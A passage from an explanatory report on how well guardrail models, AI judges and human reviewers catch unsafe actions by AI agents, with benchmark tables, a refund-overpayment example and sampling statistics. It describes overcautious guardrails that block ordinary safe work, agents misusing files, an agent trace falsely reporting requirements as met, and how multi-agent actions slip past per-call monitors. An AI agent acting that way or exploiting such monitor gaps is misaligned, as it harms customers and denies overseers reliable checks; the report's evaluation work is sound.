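| Gemini 3 Flash | General use | 71.0% | 79.3% | 18% |

Two of the chat-safety models missed nearly all of the 497 unsafe runs, with Qwen3-Guard flagging about two and LlamaGuard3 about 19. This is partly because their developers trained them for a different task. Under its standard instructions, Qwen3-Guard checks whether the assistant's last response contains violence, sexual content, personal information or other listed material. A payment to the wrong account contains none of these, except perhaps personal information.

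Guardrail models also did poorly in other tests. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a Qwen3-Guard model averaged 40.8 out of 100 over six sets of agent runs, on a score that gives safe and unsafe runs equal weight. *BraveGuard* (2026) found that existing guardrail models averaged 38.79% accuracy on runs by computer-using agents. When its researchers trained versions of the chat-safety models on agent runs, those versions averaged 82.38%. The weakness therefore seems to come mostly from how the models were trained, and developers can fix a good part of it.

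The agent-specific models in the table have the opposite weakness. AgentDoG caught 89% of the unsafe runs but also flagged about 61% of the safe ones. If only 1 run in 1,000 were unsafe and these rates still held, AgentDoG would raise about 680 false alarms for each unsafe run it caught. The number in practice would probably be lower, because ordinary safe runs don't resemble unsafe ones as closely as ATBench's do.

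AgentDoG's results also show that a high score on one test can be a poor guide to accuracy on another. It was 91.8% accurate on R-Judge, an older test with shorter runs, but only 64.0% accurate on ATBench. GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 90.8% on R-Judge to 69.0% on ATBench.

#### StepGuard and UniGuard

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, August 2026) presents a small model that can judge both proposed actions and completed runs. Its training data includes groups of runs that begin identically and then split, with the agent taking an unsafe action in one version and a safe one in the others. The data also includes harmless runs with the same tools, so that the model doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

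| Model | Average accuracy on runs | Average accuracy on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Guard | 54.7% | 75.6% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 46.5% | 77.6% |
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |

AgentDoG judged whole runs reasonably well, but its verdicts on individual steps were close to guessing. In a separate breakdown, it recognised 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones, so it would interrupt most ordinary work if used as a live guardrail.

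The chat-safety models' results differ greatly between two tests, which their respectable-looking step scores don't show. Qwen3-Guard caught none of the unsafe actions in TS-Bench-Dojo but was still right about 71% of the time because most of the actions were safe. In TS-Bench-Harm, LlamaGuard3 was 82.2% accurate, compared with 73.8% for StepGuard. That test concerns openly harmful requests, which are much closer to what chat-safety models learn to recognise. A company may therefore have good reason to keep a chat guardrail for users' requests and add another for its agents' actions.

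StepGuard's weakest run-level result was 71.2%, on ATBench. Its training data follows ATBench's categories of tools and risks, which may have helped it there. But in one experiment, a version trained on only two of the eight sources of risk was 74.9% accurate on the other six, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight, so it had evidently learned more than a list of known risks.

Small differences between models in these tests aren't very meaningful. Zheng and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 at 65.9% on ATBench, while Li and colleagues measured it at 73.7%. StepGuard is better than GPT-5.4 by one measurement and worse by the other.

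Overall, StepGuard had a sensitivity of 86.4% and a false positive rate of 21.6%. When Zheng and colleagues attached it to a working agent in two simulated environments, successful attacks fell by 77.3% on average, while the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. Task success probably fell so little, despite the high false positive rate, because ordinary safe actions are easier to recognise than those in the tests, though an agent can sometimes also finish a task another way after a block. In a third environment, which focuses on harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

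A live trial on the company's own tasks is thus better evidence about the cost of false alarms than a score on difficult examples.

Guardrails often fail when the same danger appears in an unfamiliar format. To address this, Pham, Vu and colleagues (*UNIGUARD*, October 2026) had a model rewrite 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a conversation, a single-agent run and a multi-agent run. They then trained a very small model to give the same verdict on every version of a case.

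Their main measure is F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity S:

F1 = 2PS / (P + S).

UniGuard's F1 on ATBench was 66.4, compared with 9.8 for the chat-safety model it started from and 71.1 for AgentDoG. A program that flagged all 1,000 runs would also score 66.4, because its precision would be 49.7% and its sensitivity 100%. UniGuard's F1 alone therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

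UniGuard's confidence scores are a more convincing advance. Many guardrails return a probability with their verdict, and a company may act automatically on confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. This works only if the guardrail's accuracy roughly matches its confidence. On ATBench, the average gap between the two was 7.9 percentage points for UniGuard and 33.6 for AgentDoG. Every publicly available guardrail that Pham and colleagues tested had a gap of more than 30 points on at least one benchmark. Such a guardrail might be right about 60% of the time when it reports 95% confidence.

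### What changes when there are many agents

In a multi-agent system, every call can pass its check while the combination breaks a rule. Suppose the orchestrator mistakenly delegates the same refund to two payments agents, and each sends the customer the correct $480. Both payments would pass a guardrail that inspects one payment at a time, because each has the right payee and acceptable wording. To catch the duplicate, the guardrail would need a record of what the other agent had already paid for that order.

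Something similar can happen with a single agent over many steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a project folder and later creates a public link to the folder. Each operation looks routine, but together they publish confidential data. Another example, from *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), is an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of the programming language Python to get one project running. The upgrade looks harmless at the time, but other programs depend on the old version and stop working.

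DreamGuard tries to catch such sequences by keeping a summary of the run so far and estimating both the immediate danger of each action and the risk that has built up. It can allow, hold or block an action. In tests, it stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. In a live trial, its safety rate was 72.92%, and the agent kept 90.38% of its usefulness.

These results are for single agents. If three agents had each performed one of the operations on the file, and the guardrail kept a separate summary for each agent, each summary would have contained only a third of the evidence. The company would have to feed all three agents' actions into one summary, which requires the shared trace identifiers described earlier.

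There is very little evidence about rule-breaking by several agents together. Zheng and colleagues say their tests don't cover interactions between agents. Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard partly on artificial multi-agent runs but make no claim about new kinds of failure that arise between agents. Yuan and colleagues leave the spread of risk from one agent to another for future work. A good score on any of these tests therefore only weakly supports a claim about a whole multi-agent system.

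Adding guardrails helps less than it seems if they make the same mistakes. In the example with 100 unsafe calls, the guardrail missed ten. Suppose the company adds a second guardrail that also has a sensitivity of 90%. It catches nine of those ten if its mistakes are independent of the first guardrail's, but none if it misses the same calls. Its sensitivity is 90% either way, so the company has to test it on the cases that the first guardrail missed. If a flag from either guardrail counts and their false alarms are independent, the false positive rate also doubles to about 2.4%.

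On one subset of ATBench's runs, LlamaGuard4, Qwen3-Guard and ShieldAgent all scored 0%, so a company that used all three would have been no better protected on those runs than with one. ShieldAgent caught 81.4% of unsafe runs overall, and the company could not have predicted this failure from that figure alone. GPT-5.4 and AgentDoG both scored 100% on the same subset.

Guardrails built on similar models seem more likely to share blind spots, as Reid and colleagues warned about agents, but model family isn't the only factor. AgentDoG and Qwen3-Guard are both from the Qwen3 family but got opposite results, while LlamaGuard4, from another family, failed along with Qwen3-Guard. Training and instructions probably matter at least as much. A company that wants an independent second opinion should compare the guardrails' errors case by case rather than rely on different names or suppliers.

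### When people disagree about what is unsafe

All these scores compare a guardrail's verdicts with labels, which may be wrong or disputed. Suppose the refund policy allows late refunds "in exceptional circumstances", and an agent refunds a customer who was in hospital when the deadline passed. One labeller might call this a violation and another a sensible exception. Whichever label the test uses, it will mark a guardrail wrong for giving the other.

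Label errors limit how high an accurate guardrail can score. If 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect guardrail would score 90%. A guardrail whose true accuracy is 90%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A score above 90% would suggest that the guardrail had learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

Label errors distort a guardrail's measured performance even more when unsafe calls are rare. Suppose labellers correctly mark all 100 unsafe calls in the earlier example but also wrongly mark 100 of the 99,900 safe ones as unsafe. Their labels would be 99.9% accurate, yet half of the calls marked unsafe would be safe. A perfect guardrail would flag only the 100 truly unsafe calls, so its measured sensitivity would be 50%.

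For ATBench, five reviewers checked all 1,000 runs. Two people reviewed each run, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five of the safe or unsafe labels. That is reassuring, but the reviewers belonged to the research team and were checking existing labels, so they were more likely to agree with those labels than if they had labeled the runs from scratch.

They made many more changes to the labels for the kind of danger in a run, with 165 corrections in 129 unsafe runs. Three other people then labelled 50 unsafe runs independently. On average, they matched the final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and for the type of harm, but only 67.3% of the time for how the agent had failed. The best model matched the labels for how the agent failed in 16.5% of cases. Disagreement among people explains part of that low score, but most of the gap between 16.5% and 67.3%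 comes from the model's errors.

Labelling calls by a fixed rule avoids disagreements between human labellers but doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Least-Privilege Auditing* labels a call as malicious if it matches the attacker's goal, comes after the planted instruction and doesn't occur when the same task runs without the attack. Some calls that meet all three conditions also serve the user's task, so it is unclear whether a guardrail should flag them.

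A company can limit these problems by having at least two people label each test case separately and publishing how often they agreed. It can then report the guardrail's score separately for agreed and disputed cases. If many disputes concern the same phrase in the policy, such as "exceptional circumstances", rewriting the phrase will probably help more than replacing the guardrail.

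## Measuring what a human review is worth

After the guardrail returned "allow", the $4,800 refund went to a human reviewer for a last check, and the reviewer approved it after six seconds. The approval record establishes only that someone using the reviewer's account accepted the payment at that time, though people often take such a record as proof that the reviewer checked the payment and that the payment was correct.

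### What an approval record can rule out

A reviewer can't have spent longer on a request than the time between its appearance and the decision. A short interval can therefore rule out a long check, but a long interval doesn't show that one took place. In six seconds, a person could compare $480 with $4,800 if both figures were on the screen, but probably couldn't open the order database, find the order and read its total.

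A long wait between a request and its review doesn't show that the reviewer checked anything, because the request may have sat in a queue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the reviewers wrote fewer comments.

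An approval also shows only that the reviewer accepted what the request displayed. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that coding agents ask permission to run a command without showing what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the permission prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). These figures can't show how often review fails, because people rarely report when it works.

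Automatic approval is common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of that coding agent had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An auditor therefore needs a field that shows whether a person approved the specific action or it was allowed by a standing rule the person had set weeks earlier.

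### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on this question. In it, 36 people each wrote six short Python functions with the help of a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in two, and had a visible failure that the checks caught in the other two. The researchers told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functions.

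One function had to calculate a customer's balance from charges and refunds. Its silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tested a charge with an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero and known something was wrong.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect, so an auditor would learn little from asking the refund reviewer how sure they were.

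Most participants did check the code, but many of the checks couldn't have revealed the defect.

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from less targeted checks. In 23 tasks, participants ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, participants misread evidence of the defect.

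Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of that difference must be repair time, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them resolve the others. After the researchers adjusted for task length, the amount of typing and cursor movement didn't distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. Participants spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading. A log of reviewers' clicks is therefore poor evidence of attention.

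A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This evidence is weak, because only six people were in the second situation and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). If the effect is real, an incident at the refund company might make reviewers more alert for only the next payment or two.

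The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects were tested. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 attempts fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The agent also started with faulty code in two thirds of the tasks, which should have made participants more suspicious than someone who sees one bad payment in a thousand. But nothing real depended on the result, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason.

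### A clearer trace can add confidence without accuracy

If reviewers miss errors because traces are hard to read, a better display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing system from the example of the participant who believed the log about a shopping cart. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

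The initial study used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested each design on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the refund run would look reasonable too, since every step is one the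 system should take.

For the final study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Every participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Old display | New display |
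|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted (of 24) | 11 | 11 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display but missed the same number. The gain of two correct judgements came entirely from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the old display. Participants were more confident in their wrong judgements with the new display, which is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask for a second opinion. With only 12 participants, the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

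Green check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong. The screen therefore showed the agent's own report, which is the weakest kind of record, as a completed check.

### What volume does to review

Reviewers in these experiments judged a few cases, but people who work with agents may approve dozens of actions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention to them.

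Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the actions were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is more informative because it suggests that they are willing to say no when the question interests them.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to check each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

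This was Anthropic's study of its own product, and it supported a decision to make auto mode the default. The testers had nothing to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the comparison, and the classifier could have reached 89% partly by blocking safe commands. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so developers who did modestly better under real conditions would still approve most of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

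Companies face a similar problem with code that agents write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose management had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

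| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps many of the missing reviews would have caught little, or the automatic reviews made up for them. But counting reversals is a crude measure, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves out undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

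It is harder to show that individual reviewers become less careful with practice. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier periods to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% from the reviewers' first reviews to their last. The approval rate for human-written code fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code from the agents would produce the same pattern, because reviewers would find fewer faults to comment on. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and accept that they can't rule this out.

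### A simulation in which more escalation lowers safety

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation in which the reviewers are artificial. A guardrail scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and escalates those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

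r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews before fatigue begins. If C is 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable at the 45th review and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
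| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, escalating every action is worse than escalating about two thirds of them. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about people. If reviewers stayed equally reliable all day, even at a low level, each extra escalation could only help, because even a tired reviewer catches more than no reviewer. Extra escalations do harm only when they cause reviewers to miss more problems in other requests than they catch in the added ones.

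Anthropic's testers got worse as sessions went on, which supports the direction of the curve. But they started at about 17%, so the assumption of a perfect fresh reviewer looks far too generous, at least for permission prompts. The percentages in the table shouldn't guide a real company's settings, but the argument is a good reason for it to measure how its reviewers perform late in a shift.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

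A company can measure its reviewers the same way it measures a guardrail, by giving them cases with known answers. The refund company could copy past requests, change the amount in each and put them into the normal queue at random times. The software must block these payments even if the reviewer approves them. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the text of the prompt, so that approving it never caused anything dangerous to run.

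Suppose the company plants 60 wrong payment amounts over three months. In half of them, the payment differs from the order total on the same screen. In the other half, the screen also shows the wrong amount as the order total, so the reviewer has to open the order to find the error.

| Planted error | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total is on the screen | 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
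| Correct total is only in the order | 6 of 30 | 20% | 10% to 37% |
| Both | 33 of 60 | 55% | 42% to 67% |

The combined figure of 55% depends on the half-and-half mix that the company happened to choose, and doesn't describe either kind of error. If 90% of the wrong amounts in real payments are the harder kind, the reviewers' overall sensitivity is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%. The company can estimate the real mix from errors it found by other means, such as customers' complaints and the accountants' checks.

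The company can then work out the value of an approval in the same way as for a guardrail's "allow". Say that 1 in 200 payments reaches the reviewer with a wrong amount, and that reviewers never reject a correct one. Among approved payments, the share with a wrong amount is

(0.005 × 0.73) / (0.005 × 0.73 + 0.995) ≈ 0.0037,

or about 1 in 274. The approval is worth something, but much less than most people would assume on seeing a reviewer's name beside a payment. The company also has to measure its reviewers' false positive rate.

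The result is more likely to apply to ordinary work if the planted errors are rare and resemble mistakes that the system has actually made. Reviewers who find one in every few cases will start to look for them. Planting errors at random times lets the company compare the beginning and end of a shift, provided that it plants enough in each.

Telling reviewers that they are being tested may also change how they work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. This effect is welcome, but it means the measured sensitivity may no longer hold if the company stops testing.

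Feedback may also help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they began the last three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The share of tasks with extra checks barely changed, but participants recognised the defect much more often. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

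A planted error tests whether a reviewer notices a fault, but not whether the reviewer understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly at AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and ask the people who accepted it to explain it without help from AI, as in an oral examination. If nobody could, work on that piece would stop until someone could. The refund company could run a much smaller test by asking a reviewer, soon after an approval, what the order total was and why the payment matched the policy. Zhao argues that no record of an approval can contain evidence about understanding. The reviewer's answers would provide some, although the reviewer might have learned them after clicking "approve".

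### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

A company whose reviewers miss many errors might require two approvals. If each reviewer catches 41.5% of errors and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.585², or 34%, so together they should catch 66%.

But some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose any one reviewer catches half of the errors 8% of the time and the other half 75% of the time. These are the catch rates for the hardest and easiest tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, and they average 41.5%. Even if the two reviewers never speak to each other, the pair catches

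- 1 − 0.92² = 15% of the hard errors
- 1 − 0.25² = 94% of the easy errors

and therefore about 55% overall. The errors that get past the first reviewer are mostly hard ones, so the second reviewer catches only 22% of what is left.

| Reviewers | Caught if every error were equally hard | Caught with the mix of hard and easy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 66% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% |

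For two reviewers, the general formula is

share caught = 1 − (1 − m)² − v,

where m is the average catch rate and v is the variance of the catch rate from one error to another. Here v is 0.335² = 0.112, which accounts for the gap of 11 percentage points. The example uses the two extremes, so it exaggerates the effect. With all six tasks from the experiment, independence predicts 63% and the formula gives 59%.

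The same thing happens when one of the reviewers is a machine. In Anthropic's test, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The human testers caught only 6 of these (5%), although they caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. A person reviewing the commands this classifier allows would therefore catch dangerous ones at about a third of the rate that their record on the blocked commands would suggest.

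Shared information makes the overlap worse. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a payment may do little more than copy that decision. Reviewers can also share a source without knowing it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand proposed code changes or guide their reviews. Two people who read the same misleading AI summary could easily overlook the same defect.

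As with two guardrails, the refund company can measure the overlap by having both reviewers judge the same test cases separately. Requiring two approvals without adding staff would double everyone's queue, and the resulting fatigue could cancel the benefit. Giving each reviewer a different job, such as checking the amount against the order or the payee against the customer's account, would probably help more than asking both for a general opinion.

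### What people can add

These results reflect badly on the approve button, but some judgements need a person because no fixed rule could settle them in advance. In the Magentic-UI studies, participants changed their goals as they saw what was available, and they disagreed about what counted as a good answer. One was happy with five of the six recipes the agent should have found. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and only the user could know whether that was true.

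*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer doesn't by itself make oversight reliable, and that developers should design for the limits of human attention. It recommends pauses at important decisions, training in recognising fatigue, and rotation of reviewers. These proposals are based on earlier research on automation, and the paper doesn't test them.

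In the coding experiment, participants who checked a risk specific to the task fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases, while the rest fixed it in only 2 of 31. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Better programmers may also choose better checks, so we can't tell how much expertise or the check would help by itself.

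A reviewer with a specific question often wouldn't need new information. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling, so the percentages are approximate. The refund run fits the pattern, with $480 and $4,800 one step apart in the log.

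If the refund company automatically compared each refund with the order database, it could send the reviewer only the mismatches, along with both figures and the customer's messages. The reviewer would then have to decide whether there was a good reason to refund more than the order cost, such as a promise a colleague had made by phone.

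## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

The $4,800 refund shows that the system can pay ten times too much, but not how often it does. To claim that "fewer than one refund in a thousand is wrong", the company would have to infer the rate from a sample, because nobody has examined most of the refunds.

### Choosing the sample

The company first has to define "wrong". If it means any payment that differs from the order total, a goodwill payment that a manager promised by phone would count as an error. Trying the definition on a few runs usually exposes such problems. In their study of failed multi-agent runs, Wang and colleagues tested their labelling scheme on 20 runs and found 14 points where it didn't fit.

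The company also has to decide which runs the claim covers. The payment provider's list of transfers is a good starting point because it includes payments the tracing software missed. The list omits refunds the system wrongly refused, so estimating those errors requires a sample of customers' requests. Leaving out runs that are hard to review can also distort the estimate. Wang and colleagues dropped seven transcripts of more than 200,000 characters because they were too long to read in one pass. If the refund company did the same, it would exclude the runs with the most opportunities for error.

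Software should then pick refunds at random, and before seeing any results, the company should decide how many to check. If it instead stops checking once the error rate looks low enough, its estimate will probably be too low.

Refunds that a guardrail or a customer has flagged need a separate sample, because they are much more likely to be wrong. If the system pays 100,000 refunds in a quarter and 2,000 of them are flagged, one sample would come from those 2,000 and another from the remaining 98,000.

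| Group | Refunds | Checked | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

Adding the two samples together gives 65 wrong refunds in 1,200, or 5.4%, which is far too high because flagged refunds make up a sixth of the sample but only a fiftieth of the total. Weighting each group by its real size gives

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 1.1%,

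with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where each wrong refund in the sample represents 98 in the total. That group also contains an estimated 490 wrong refunds, nearly as many as the 600 among the flagged ones, so a company that checked only flagged refunds would miss almost half of its errors.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a finer version of this method for online content. A model scores each item for risk, riskier items are more likely to be sampled, and each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of its sampling probability.

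If 3 refunds in a sample of 1,000 are wrong and another 7 cannot be judged either way, between 0.3% and 1.0% of the sampled refunds are wrong. Sampling error adds further uncertainty to any estimate for all refunds.

### How much a clean sample proves

If a random sample of 300 refunds contains no wrong ones, the true rate could still be about 1%, ten times the company's limit. The calculation is the same as for guardrail tests. To support "fewer than one in a thousand" with 95% confidence, the company would need to sample 2,995 refunds and find no errors, or about 4,740 and find no more than one.

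These numbers assume that each observation is independent. An auditor who counts steps instead of runs can easily break this assumption, because steps in one run share a request, instructions and earlier mistakes. If the orchestrator misreads an order at the start, several later steps may be wrong for that reason alone.

Let m be the number of steps from each run and ρ ("rho") the correlation between two steps in the same run. A correlation of 0 means that they are no more alike than steps from different runs, and 1 means that they always have the same result. If one step has variance σ², the total for a run has variance

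mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the steps were independent. With 20 steps from each of 50 runs and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 1,000 steps therefore give only as much information as about 1,000/4.8 = 208 independent steps.

| Correlation within a run | Design effect | Equivalent independent steps | Highest rate compatible with no bad steps |
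|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 513 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 208 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5.8% |

The last column is approximate. The company can't estimate the correlation from a sample with no bad steps, so it has to use earlier failures or count runs instead.

Reading more of each run helps little. With a correlation of 0.2, 50 runs provide at most as much information as 50/0.2 = 250 independent steps, however long the runs are. Labelling five steps from each of 200 runs would take the company the same amount of work and provide the equivalent of 556 independent steps.

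Whole runs can also be related, for example because they use the same faulty price list. The 700 or so agents that coordinated in the Hugging Face incident are closer to one observation than to 700. One way to account for this is to resample whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, calculated its confidence intervals by drawing 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate. It did this 10,000 times. Each draw kept or dropped all of a paper's reviews together, so the intervals accounted for similarity between reviews of the same paper. The refund company could resample whole days in the same way, as long as its sample contained some errors.

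### Using language models to read transcripts

Software can compare a refund with an order total, but deciding whether an agent misled a customer requires reading the conversation. Evaluators increasingly use a language model, called a judge, for this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used judges based on GPT-5 to analyse about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

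To check a judge, people label a random sample of the same transcripts without seeing its verdicts. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. If only 1% of runs are bad, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten bad ones, which is too few to measure sensitivity well. The company may therefore need to sample suspicious runs more heavily and correct the estimates for the uneven sampling.

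The people and the judge also need to use the same definition. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a Claude model looked for the origin of each failure and, in 37 of 88 runs, placed it before the step that people had labelled decisive. These placements aren't necessarily errors, because the earliest deviation can come before the decisive step.

Benchmarks such as Who&When show that models are getting better at reading traces but still miss the decisive step in about half of failed runs. Recognising that a run contains a behaviour is often easier than finding the decisive step, so these scores can't be used as estimates of a judge's sensitivity. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets it covers tests the whole chain of evidence behind an agent's conclusion.

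In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested a judge in much more detail, comparing the automatic quality gate for their company's food and drink ordering agent with careful human review. In one batch of test conversations, reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the gate caught two. In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none.

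The judge had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". It also filed the problem there in one type of conversation where a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked the agent to confirm the order. The gate did not use any of the three scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

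The test used difficult conversations generated for a single product, so the gate's 0% and 22% catch rates may not apply elsewhere. The wiring fault still matters, because a company that tested only the judge's notes would have greatly overestimated how well its gate worked. The human labels were incomplete. Two people separately read 80 conversations and flagged 15 and 9 of them, with only 8 in common.

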